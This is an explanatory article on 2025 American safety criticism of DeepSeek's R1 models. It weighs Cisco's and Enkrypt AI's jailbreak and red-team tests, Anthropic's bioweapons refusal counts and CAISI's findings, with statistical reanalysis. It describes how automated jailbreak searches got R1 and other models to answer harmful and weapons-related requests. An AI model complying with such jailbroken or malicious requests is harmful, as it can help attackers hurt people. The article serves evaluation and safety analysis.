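# American safety criticism of DeepSeek's AI models in 2025

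## Who criticised DeepSeek's safety in 2025, and what did they claim?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that Liang Wenfeng founded in Hangzhou in July 2023. In 2025 his hedge fund, High-Flyer, owned and funded it. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as o1, a similar model sold by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By the end of January, American security firms were calling R1 unsafe. Two of DeepSeek's American competitors also criticised its safety in February and March, as did a US government agency in September.

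The critics mainly complained that R1 would help with nearly anything, including weapons questions that American developers train their models to refuse. Several also argued that nobody should rely on a model whose maker answers to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Much of the confusion in the debate came from treating these two complaints as one.

### The release of R1

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, code and reasoning. Anyone could chat with it for free on the company's website, while developers paid $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

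That same Monday, investors rushed to sell technology shares. Nusca (2025) reported in *DeepSeek*, an edition of Fortune's technology newsletter, that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its share price. This wiped out roughly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. Oracle, a main investor in a newly announced $500 billion AI project, fell by about 15%. People were frightened by DeepSeek's claim that it had developed its model for under $6 million, perhaps 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI. If that was right, a rival could cheaply match what American companies had spent fortunes to build, and then give it away. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told Fortune he could imagine "a world where companies stop using OpenAI at scale".

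Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought people were "way overreacting" to R1. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year for some time, and that R1 fit that trend. He saw the new development as a Chinese company having reached it.

The first safety tests came out four days after the stock market crash. The timing helps explain why so many people heard about them, though it is little evidence of whether the tests were any good. Enkrypt AI (2025), one of the two firms that published that day, opened its announcement by citing the losses R1 had caused.

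### Free weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. R1 has 671 billion of them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control and sell access to the models. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek put its weights online for anyone to download. The licence lets people run the model, change it and sell what they make from it. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, trained on R1's output, for people without the hardware to run R1.

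*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says much of the danger is that anyone who downloads the model can alter it, including its safety mechanisms. They can retrain it to stop declining requests, for example, and DeepSeek cannot take back or repair a copy once someone has it.

Free weights can also protect users' privacy, because a company can run the model on its own machines without sending DeepSeek anything, whereas the app sends every conversation to DeepSeek's servers. In a 2025 headline, "DeepSeek" could mean the company, the app, the paid service for programmers or the downloadable model, and a warning about one may not be true of another.

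It could also mean different models. DeepSeek released an updated R1, R1-0528, in May 2025 and a successor, V3.1, in August, so test results for one model may not apply to the next. By late 2026, DeepSeek had commissioned an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). A Chinese safety group had also found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, though gaps remained, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

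### Refusals, jailbreaks and safeguards

The tests use a few terms, which a harmless example can explain. Suppose a bookshop wants a chatbot that will discuss detective novels without revealing the murderer.

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is told not to reveal the murderer in crime novels. If a customer asks who did it and the chatbot declines to say, that is a refusal, and the share of such requests it declines is its refusal rate. A jailbreak is a wording of the question that gets the chatbot to name the murderer anyway. If the bookshop tries an attack on 50 novels and gets the murderer's name for 20 of them, the attack success rate is 40%. A higher rate is worse. Cisco, the American networking and security company, used the measure this way, as the percentage of harmful behaviours for which its attack found a working jailbreak.

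Refusal rates and attack success rates measure different things. A chatbot might refuse every prohibited request that is made plainly and still give in to a determined attacker every time. Both rates would then be 100%.

The bookshop can use two kinds of safeguard. It can train the chatbot itself not to name murderers. This is a model-level safeguard, and because it is in the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets it too, though they can try to train it away. Or the shop can run a second program that checks each answer before the customer sees it and deletes any that names the culprit. This is a system-level safeguard, and it protects only the shop's own website.

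R1 did have some safety training. The technical paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a late stage of training meant to improve the model's "helpfulness and harmlessness". Tests of how well this worked may give different results depending on which version of R1 they used. CrowdStrike, a security firm, ran the raw, downloaded R1 for its study *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. It did so to keep any filters on DeepSeek's app or paid service from affecting the results. Outsiders cannot do the same with o1, which they can reach only through a hosted service. Testing a downloaded R1 against a hosted American model may therefore mean comparing a model without filters to one with them. This is a little unfair to DeepSeek as a judgement of its training, but quite fair as a judgement of what a malicious person could get hold of, because such a person could download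 R1 without the filters.

### Capability, safeguards and trust in the owner

Of DeepSeek's critics, Anthropic made the most alarming claims about R1 and biological weapons, but it consistently expressed little concern that the model knew or could work out dangerous information that a person could not easily find elsewhere. "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," Amodei said on ChinaTalk. The following month, Anthropic (2025) told the White House that DeepSeek did not show "direct national security-relevant capabilities". In September, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, wrote to Congress that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks" (Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*).

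Anthropic's complaint was about whether R1 refuses dangerous requests, which is separate from how much dangerous knowledge it has. A model with little such knowledge can reveal little, at least for now, even if it answers every request. But Amodei thought models were improving fast and might become dangerous in this way later in 2025 or in 2026. He worried that a company that released a weak model without safeguards might then release a strong one the same way. His argument therefore rests partly on a forecast about DeepSeek's future models and conduct, which a refusal test of R1 can support only to a limited extent.

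Some criticism concerned trust in the models' owner, including who sees users' data, whether the models repeat official propaganda or avoid subjects that Beijing censors, and whether the Chinese state could order changes to them. Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, devoted most of what he wrote about DeepSeek to such questions. Lehane (2025) called the company "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", likened it to the telecoms firm Huawei, and warned that the CCP could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. Jailbreak tests cannot confirm or refute these claims. The concerns also depend heavily on whether the subject is the app or the downloaded file, which OpenAI had left unclear, as Wiggers (2025) noted in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*.

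The press and some of the critics conflated harmful answers with political censorship. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), Fortune's article on Cisco's test, moved directly from harmful answers to the Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek's chatbot had dodged a question about the massacre, then answered accurately when a user reworded the request. This is technically a jailbreak too, but it bypassed political censorship, which most of Fortune's readers would presumably welcome.

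Lehane also wrote in his filing that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and he attributed this to the CCP's attitude to American property rights. As evidence he linked to Cisco's blog post, but Cisco had speculated instead that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms".

*Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), the written addendum to Clark's June appearance before a House committee, discusses R1's abilities, its refusals and its pro-CCP bias separately. In his opening statement, though, Clark connected two of these topics, telling the committee that the main place Anthropic saw any sign of intervention in DeepSeek's models was in making them conform to party doctrine.

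### The critics

Anthropic and OpenAI competed with DeepSeek, since both sell access to closed models and R1 was a free alternative. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* pointed out that neither company mentioned, when writing to the government, how open models might affect its own business. Anthropic had run R1 through some of the national security risk tests it uses on its own models, while OpenAI's filing presented no safety test of its own.

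Cisco and Enkrypt AI, two of the security firms that criticised R1, sell protection for AI systems. Cisco's researchers, who worked with academics at the University of Pennsylvania, had come from Robust Intelligence, a start-up that Cisco had bought. They used a method similar to the one in a Cisco product called AI Defense, and closed their summary by recommending "third-party guardrails". The chief executive of Enkrypt AI, a Boston start-up, likewise concluded that R1 needed guardrails and continuous monitoring. SecurityWeek noted that several other security firms had published findings about DeepSeek in the same few days. Firms like these benefit more if customers adopt R1 and worry about its safety than if DeepSeek fails.

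The government's critic was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and it could use private tests it had built with universities and other federal agencies. It also had a national interest to promote. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* calls the centre a key part of the agency's work to advance American leadership in AI, and in the same announcement Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates".

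The main criticisms appeared in this order:

| Date (2025) | Critic | Model | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Cisco, with the University of Pennsylvania | R1 | Attack success rate of 100% |
| 31 January | Enkrypt AI | R1 | "11x more likely" than o1 to produce harmful output |
| 5 February | Amodei of Anthropic, on ChinaTalk | DeepSeek models, version not named | "Absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving out bioweapons information |
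| 6 March | Anthropic, filing to the White House | R1 | Answered most questions about biological weaponization |
| 13 March | Lehane for OpenAI, filing to the White House | R1 and DeepSeek's models generally | DeepSeek is "state-controlled" and a risk to privacy and security |
| 25 June | Clark of Anthropic, testimony to the House | R1-0528 | Refused only 4 of 24 questions about biological weaponization |
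| 10 September | Clark, written answers to the House | R1-0528 | The same 4 of 24 |
| 30 September | CAISI, in an announcement by NIST | R1-0528 | Answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the US models |

The table's eight entries rest on about five separate tests: one each by Cisco, Enkrypt AI and CAISI, and two by Anthropic, on the original R1 and on the May update. Clark gave the same figure in June and September. Amodei's remark and Anthropic's March filing probably describe the same early round of testing. OpenAI took its evidence of harmful answers from Cisco, as did CSIS when it wrote that DeepSeek had failed to block a single harmful prompt.

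## What did Anthropic's bioweapons tests of DeepSeek find?

Anthropic tested R1 early in 2025 and the updated R1-0528 a few months later. Both times, it reported that the model answered most questions about biological weapons, including ones it should have refused. The company described these results publicly four times between February and September, and its claims became milder as it gave more detail. In February, it said DeepSeek's model had no protection at all. In June, when it first gave numbers, it reported that R1-0528 refused a few of the questions and that Anthropic's own models answered about half.

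### The February interview

Dario Amodei first described the results in an interview with Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk. Anthropic's national security tests check whether a model can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse on these tests than essentially every other model Anthropic had tried, because there were "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" to stop it from producing this information. He was answering Schneider's question about whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek, and he also called its staff talented engineers and urged them to take the risks of AI seriously.

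Amodei's statement mixes two measurements. He introduced the test as one of dangerous knowledge, on which the worst model would be the one that knows the most, but the result he gave was about refusals. A listener could easily conclude that R1 was the most dangerous source of bioweapons information Anthropic had ever seen, though Amodei ruled that out in his next sentence, when he said he didn't think today's models were "literally dangerous".

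He also left out nearly all the details needed to check the claim. He didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, though the company's later statements suggest it was R1. He gave no refusal rate or number of questions and didn't name any of the models that had done better.

### "Most" questions in March

Anthropic (2025) wrote in a 6 March filing to the White House that R1 had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, "even when formulated with a clearly malicious intent".

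This is more informative than Amodei's remark because it mentions malicious intent. A student or a vaccine researcher could ask many questions about dangerous germs, and a model that answers them isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. That excuse doesn't apply if the person asking has made a harmful purpose clear.

But "most" is weaker than what Amodei had said, since a model with absolutely no blocks would answer everything. Perhaps by "blocks" he meant filters, which a downloaded copy of R1 doesn't have, or perhaps he was speaking loosely. R1 probably did refuse occasionally, because Clark wrote in June that both R1 models were "rarely refusing" such questions.

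Just before its paragraph on R1, the filing also reported that Anthropic's own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. It said DeepSeek had no direct capabilities of this kind. So Anthropic was more worried about its own model's capabilities, and about the DeepSeek model's compliance with harmful requests. It cited both concerns as reasons for the government to build up its ability to test AI models quickly.

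Two weeks later, Anthropic published *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), a post on a year's work by its in-house team that looks for dangerous abilities in models. The post reported that AI models in general were showing early warning signs, including expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but still fell short of the point where Anthropic would see a substantially higher risk to national security.

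### The 24 questions

Anthropic first gave figures on 25 June, in Clark's written testimony. The company had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization to R1-0528 and to two Claude 4 models. Experts had rated all 24 as concerning. Clark reported these results:

| Model | Refused | Did not refuse | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| One Claude 4 model | 13 | 11 | 54% |
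| Another Claude 4 model | 12 | 12 | 50% |

He didn't say which Claude models these were, but they were presumably Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, since Anthropic had released those two Claude 4 models in May.

R1-0528 refused 4 of the 24 questions (17%), while the Claude models refused 13 (54%) and 12 (50%), about three times as many. R1-0528 also answered 20 questions, less than twice as many as the 11 and 12 the Claude models answered. Both comparisons are correct, but "three times" makes the gap sound bigger, so a critic of DeepSeek would naturally choose it.

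Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a rough estimate of how likely a gap this large would be by chance with only 24 questions per model. R1-0528 refused 4 questions, and one Claude model refused 13. If those 17 refusals had fallen at random among the two models' 48 responses, a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). For the Claude model with 12 refusals, the figure is 3% (p = 0.030). Both figures are below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

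McNemar's test would fit better than Fisher's here, because Fisher's test assumes that each model faced a separate set of questions, and all the models faced the same 24. McNemar's test compares two models by counting only the questions that one refused and the other answered. Running it requires knowing which questions each model refused, and Anthropic hasn't published that.

The range of possible p-values can still be calculated. If Claude refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused, plus nine more, the models differed on nine questions, and Claude was the one that refused each time. The probability of that happening by chance is the same as that of nine coin tosses all landing the same way, which is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.004. If the two models refused completely different questions, they differed on 17, with Claude refusing 13 and R1-0528 refusing 4. That gives p = 0.049, just under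 the 0.05 threshold. For the Claude model with 12 refusals, the range is 0.008 to 0.077, and the result misses the threshold if that model and R1-0528 had no more than one refused question in common.

The stronger end of these ranges is more likely. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 high-risk biology questions and found that models that refuse often tend to refuse nearly everything that less cautious models refuse. If the same pattern held for Anthropic's 24 questions, Claude also refused most or all of the four questions that R1-0528 refused, and the gap between the two models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

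A bigger weakness is that someone had to judge which responses were refusals. If a stricter reader had counted two more of R1-0528's responses as refusals, Fisher's test would give p-values of 0.08 and 0.14, and neither comparison would be significant.

### The 50% threshold

Clark wrote in his testimony that R1-0528 fell "significantly below the expected 50% refusal threshold" for such dangerous content. The statistics support him, since a model with a 50% chance of refusing each question would refuse four or fewer out of 24 less than once in a thousand tries.

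By this standard the Claude models barely pass, with one exactly on the threshold and the other one question above it. Clark didn't explain who chose 50% or why.

A 50% pass mark is strange, because if a model should refuse all 24 questions, the mark should be close to 100%. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology prompts that asked for practical help with something harmful and gave no legitimate reason. They expected any well-behaved model to refuse at least 95% of the time. Anthropic may have settled for 50% because many of its questions also had honest uses, even though experts found them concerning. If so, some of the 20 answers R1-0528 gave were acceptable, and its 17% refusal rate is less damning than it looks. It's impossible to tell how many were acceptable without seeing the questions.

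### What Congress heard

Clark spoke less carefully at the hearing on 25 June than he had in writing. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed the committee a harmful request about eating disorders that his staff had typed into Claude and DeepSeek. Claude had declined it, and DeepSeek had complied. Clark agreed that this was unacceptable and added that DeepSeek tests for alignment with party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that", according to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025).

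This claim goes further than his evidence. His written testimony for the same hearing records four refusals by R1-0528 on biological weapons, a topic that has little to do with party doctrine. The claim also goes further than his opening statement, in which he called doctrine the main area of intervention, not the only one, and so allowed for some weak safety training.

After the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan sent Clark written questions. In one, she assumed that R1 would answer clearly malicious questions about biological weapons, while "U.S. models like Claude consistently refuse those same requests". Clark replied on 10 September with the same counts as in June, but left out the percentages and the 50% threshold. He didn't tell Stevens that her premise about Claude was wrong, although the Claude models had failed to refuse 11 and 12 of the 24 questions.

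Stevens's wording may be defensible. She asked about prompts with plainly malicious intent, while Clark said only that the 24 questions were expert-level and that experts found them concerning. Claude might refuse nearly every openly malicious request and still answer half of a set of technical questions with no stated motive. Any figures showing this would support Anthropic's case much better than the ones Clark gave, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

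He also wrote to Stevens that "uninhibited" models like R1-0528 could help people towards harmful goals "that properly safeguarded models would refuse to abet". He presumably counted Claude among the properly safeguarded models, but in the only comparison Anthropic has published, Claude refused about half the time.

### Were Claude's filters on?

Claude's score might have been modest because Anthropic switched off its filters for the test. Anthropic protects some of its models with filters as well as training, and Clark didn't say whether they were on. If they were off, the public versions of Claude may have refused far more than half of the questions.

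In later tests by other people, Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90% of the BioTIER questions and Claude Sonnet 4 only 28%. Marshall and colleagues, who counted requests stopped by a filter as refusals, attribute such differences to the extra protection Anthropic gives its most capable models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets models practical tasks in biology, found a similar split. Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the time on one task, while Sonnet 4 never refused on any task.

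In Anthropic's test, the two Claude models were one question apart. If they were Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Opus 4's filters had been running, Opus 4 should have refused many more questions than Sonnet 4. The near-tie suggests Anthropic tested the models without filters. This isn't conclusive, since the other tests, published in 2026, used different questions, and Anthropic could have changed its filters by then.

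If the filters were off, the test fairly compares the two companies' training. It shows that Anthropic had trained its models to refuse more than DeepSeek had, though Claude still answered about half of the questions without a filter. If the filters were on, an ordinary customer could have got Claude to answer about half of a set of questions that Anthropic considered dangerous. Anthropic would surely prefer people to believe the filters were off, but Clark did not say whether they were.

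The same doubt applies to DeepSeek, because Clark didn't say whether Anthropic had run R1-0528 on its own machines or used DeepSeek's online service, which might have had filters too.

### What R1 knew about biology

Anthropic's tests of knowledge and skill suggested less cause for concern about DeepSeek's models than its tests of refusal did. Clark described a set of evaluations on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, in which the original R1 scored about 17 out of 100 and R1-0528 about 22. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released between the two, scored about 50, and Claude Sonnet 4 over 80. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, R1-0528 did no better than a Claude model from October 2024.

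These scores fit the reassurances about R1's capabilities that Anthropic gave the White House in March and Congress in September. Both reassurances appear beside the complaints about refusals, so quoting only the complaints omits Anthropic's findings about capability. How much an answer from a model this weak would help an attacker is a separate question.

Clark did mention one "interesting exception to the general trend," but he gave it less attention than it deserved. On a subset of especially hard questions in one of the biological weaponization evaluations, both companies' models beat human experts, and R1 beat the newest Claude models. Later in the same testimony, Clark wrote that if a model outscored the leading American ones on these evaluations, Anthropic would consider its capabilities worthy of national security attention. R1 had done so on this subset.

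R1 may have led because Claude refused some of the hard questions and got no marks for them, not because R1 knew more. Clark gave no score for either company's models on this subset, and he didn't say how the test treated refusals. The lead could also be due to chance, particularly if the subset was small.

### What Anthropic has not published

The 24 questions are still secret. Publishing them could give ideas to someone who wants to make biological weapons. Clark also argued that national security tests should stay private so that AI developers can't "game" them, for instance by training a model on the questions.

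But a tester can keep the questions secret and still let others check the work. Weidener and colleagues withheld the text of their 15 prompts but published the rules for choosing them, how each model responded to each one, and a digital fingerprint of each prompt, so that a researcher who obtains the text can confirm that nobody has altered it. If Anthropic did the same, anyone could quickly run McNemar's test on its results.

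A more serious gap is that Anthropic hasn't explained how it graded hedged or vague answers. A model can attach warnings to its answer, or give general background instead of the details requested, and testers must decide whether either counts as a refusal. Marshall and colleagues counted an answer with warnings as an answer, and vague background as a refusal. Weidener and colleagues used five categories instead of two, and found that half of the 18 leading models they examined often hedged and then helped anyway when a prompt involved a dangerous germ or toxin.

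Anthropic also hasn't reported how many times it asked each question. The same model can refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, which is why Marshall and colleagues asked each question ten times and Weidener and colleagues asked each five times. Clark's whole numbers could come from a single attempt at each question.

Even less is known about the first test, the one behind Amodei's remark. Anthropic hasn't released any figures from it or a list of the other models involved. Clark credited the analysis of R1 to the Frontier Red Team, but the team doesn't appear to have published a fuller account. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have replied to Anthropic in public. It could have challenged the results or rerun the tests with its own questions, but its silence doesn't make Anthropic's figures more reliable.

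### Was R1 "the worst"?

The significance of R1's ranking as the worst model depends heavily on which other models Anthropic tested. If they were mostly its own and those of a few cautious American competitors, R1 could easily have come last without being unusual among AI models in general.

Two of the 2026 studies ranked many models by how readily they refused dangerous biology questions. In Marshall and colleagues' test of 52 models, a DeepSeek model came last. V3.1, the successor to R1-0528, refused just 5.6% of the high-risk questions, which is good support for the general complaint that DeepSeek's models refuse very little. But the models from Mistral, a French developer, refused only about 10%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 models only roughly 9% to 12%. The test did not include R1 itself.

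Weidener and colleagues included an R1 model among the 19 they tested, and it didn't come last. On the 15 prompts that every model should refuse, DeepSeek's V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, each refused no more than 1.3% of the time. R1 was in a middle group with refusal rates from 9% to 73%. Its rate may slightly overstate how often the model itself refused, because the count included anything blocked by the online services the researchers used to reach the models. The prompts were also all about designing proteins, so R1 might have done worse on Anthropic's questions.

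Meta had released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, two months before Amodei's interview, but Amodei never said whether Anthropic had tested it. If it had, and if the model behaved as it later did for Weidener and colleagues, R1 would probably not have been the worst model Anthropic had ever seen.

His remark is therefore decent evidence that R1 refused less than the models Anthropic was used to testing. The June figures for R1-0528 and the later results for V3.1 and V3.2 support this. But the remark does little to show that R1 was worse than every other model then available, and Anthropic's own later statements contradict the claim that R1 never refused.

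## What did the security firms' jailbreak tests show?

Amodei had called DeepSeek's model the worst Anthropic had tested but hadn't named the others. Cisco and Enkrypt AI named the models they compared with R1, and R1 gave more harmful answers than any of them in both firms' tests. But in Cisco's test, which got far more attention, Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did only somewhat better.

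### Cisco's 50 requests

Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania took their requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences on equal terms. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the set, covered 33 models and 18 attack methods. According to Cisco, the set has 400 requests in seven categories, including chemical weapons, cybercrime, harassment and copyright infringement. A model can therefore do badly on HarmBench without producing anything about weapons.

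The researchers drew 50 of the 400 requests at random. Their sample covered six of the seven categories. The missing one was probably copyright, the only category absent from Dyos's list of what R1 had provided. The sample averaged about eight requests per category, too few to say much about how R1 handles weapons or any other single subject.

A program then searched for a working jailbreak for each request. To make the results easier to reproduce, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to 0. Software sorted refusals from answers, and people checked the jailbreaks that seemed to have worked. The assessment cost less than $50.

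Cisco counted an attack as successful if the model gave an "affirmative answer". It didn't report whether the answers were correct or whether they would have helped anyone do harm.

These were the results, with the number of successes worked out from the percentages:

| Model | Developer | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
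| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Press reports disagree about Claude's score in Cisco's test, but the right figure is 36%. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, which reproduced Cisco's chart, gives 36%, while HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives 26%, the same as o1-preview. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that o1 scored 26% and that the models other than o1 and R1 ranged from 36% to 96%. Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini all scored well above 36%, so the lowest score in that range must be Claude's.

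### Was R1 worse than Llama?

The attack on R1 succeeded on all 50 sampled requests, but it might still fail on some of the full 400. If it failed on 7% of them, a random sample of 50 would include none of those failures about 2.7% of the time (0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.027). If it failed on much more than 7%, 50 successes out of 50 would be too unlikely to take seriously. The confidence interval for the attack's success rate on R1 therefore runs from about 93% to 100%.

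Llama's 96% falls inside that interval and GPT-4o's 86% falls outside it, but this comparison is rough. Assuming that Cisco gave every model the same 50 requests, a better comparison is McNemar's test, which counts only the requests on which two models differed. R1 blocked none of the requests, so it differed from another model on every request that the other model blocked.

Llama withstood two of Cisco's attacks that succeeded against R1, and GPT-4o withstood seven. If R1 and Llama were equally easy to jailbreak, both differences would favour the same model half the time (p = 0.5). If R1 and GPT-4o were equally easy to jailbreak, all seven differences would favour the same model only 1.6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016). Cisco's data therefore show that R1 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o, but not that it was easier to jailbreak than Llama.

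R1 may still have been weaker than Llama. An attack that nearly always works is a poor way to rank weak models. Cisco's figures would look the same if R1 had failed at once and Llama only after many attempts. A gentler test might have shown a difference between them.

The difference between R1 and GPT-4o is probably real, but a company that chose GPT-4o for safety would still have had a model on which this attack succeeded six times in seven. Both models did much worse than Claude and o1-preview. These larger differences don't follow nationality, since American companies made both the best model in the test and the one whose results can't be distinguished from R1's.

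The two models with the highest jailbreak success rates, R1 and Llama, were also the only two with open weights. Cisco didn't say whether it ran these two without filters, or whether filters helped any of the closed models, so part of the gap may come from filters rather than the models' training.

### How the press reported the test

Few people who read about Cisco's test would have learned that Llama did about as badly as R1. Tangermann mentioned Llama's 96% only near the end of his Futurism article, *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*. In Fortune, Dyos also wrote that R1 had failed every test, and he compared it only with o1-preview, at 26%. Gizmodo's headline, *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*, was fair but incomplete, since Llama and GPT-4o would surely have got an F by the same standard.

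GPT-4o's result was even easier to miss. Techzine credited chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with robust guardrails, in contrast to R1, and wrote that only Llama came close to R1's score. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed the 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. Fisher (2025) gave one of the more accurate accounts in *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”*, published by a trade publication for customer service managers. He wrote that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI had over a million paying business users despite GPT-4o's 86%, and concluded that many organisations seemed not to mind.

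"Failed every test" also makes the exercise sound broader than it was. Cisco tried only one kind of attack, using 50 requests, and R1 failed on all of them.

Cisco had framed the story this way itself, which partly excuses the journalists. It wrote in its summary that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". Llama's partial resistance amounted to withstanding two of 50 attacks. In the text of the results, Cisco's researchers discussed only one other model, o1. The rest appeared only in a chart and a table, and a few readers who noticed them complained in the comments that Llama and GPT-4o had hardly done better than R1. Lehane later cited this post in OpenAI's filing against DeepSeek, although it listed an 86% attack success rate for OpenAI's own GPT-4o.

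### Did cheap training weaken R1's safeguards?

Cisco speculated that DeepSeek's cheap training methods had "compromised" R1's safety. The methods it named were reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers), chain-of-thought reasoning (having the model work through a problem in steps) and distillation (training a small model on a large one's output).

Cisco's results don't show whether R1's training damaged its safeguards or whether DeepSeek had never built strong ones, because Cisco didn't run the same attack on V3, the earlier DeepSeek model from which the company made R1. If V3 had resisted the attack and R1 had not, the extra training would have been a plausible cause.

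Cisco's results fit the theory poorly. o1-preview is a reasoning model like R1, yet it resisted the attack best of the six models. The attack nearly always worked on Llama and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models and came from companies with far larger budgets than DeepSeek's. Distillation is also an unlikely cause. By Cisco's own description, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from R1, which can't have weakened R1 itself.

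Later evidence bears on the reasoning part of the theory. V3.1 can answer with or without reasoning first, and *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models, gives results for both settings. Of 120 harmful prompts, 26.7% succeeded with reasoning on and 28.3% with it off, a difference of two prompts. With jailbreaks, the rates were 25.0% and 34.4%, so reasoning seems, if anything, to have made the model safer. Cisco also found this effect, but much larger, when it tested closed American models in 2026. In Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on.

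Neither result rules out damage from DeepSeek's training methods, because both concern what happens when a trained model reasons before it answers. The FlagEval researchers also cite earlier work by Marjanović and colleagues in which reasoning models such as R1 were more vulnerable than older models that don't reason. So Cisco may have been right about R1, but it had no good evidence when it made the claim.

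A more mundane explanation is that DeepSeek put little emphasis on safety. One reader suggested this to Cisco at the time and called the word "compromised" inflammatory. Cisco's researchers later moved towards a similar view of open-weight models in general. In a second study, described in Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, they wrote that "alignment strategies and lab priorities significantly influence resilience".

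### Enkrypt AI's multiples

Enkrypt AI announced its results mostly as ratios. The most quoted was that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. That ratio could mean rates of 99% and 9%, or of 1.1% and 0.1%, and the first pair would be much more alarming.

Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report on LLM DeepSeek R1* (2025) gives R1's own rates, and dividing them by the ratios recovers approximate rates for the other models. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The figures for the other three models below are therefore estimates, with Enkrypt's ratios in brackets:

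| Type of output | R1 | o1 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | 4% (11×) | 7.5% (6×) | 18% (2.5×) |
| "Insecure code" | 78% | 17% (4.5×) | 31% (2.5×) | 62% (1.25×) |
| "CBRN" content | 13% | 4% (3.5×) | 4% (3.5×) | 6.5% (2×) |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | 2.7% (2.5×) | About 0% | 1.5% (4.5×) |
| Biased output | 83% | Similar to R1 | 28% (3×) | Similar to R1 |

The 11-fold gap in harmful content is also large in absolute terms, at 45% against about 4%. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison model, and it was 2.5-fold against GPT-4o, which many more people used.

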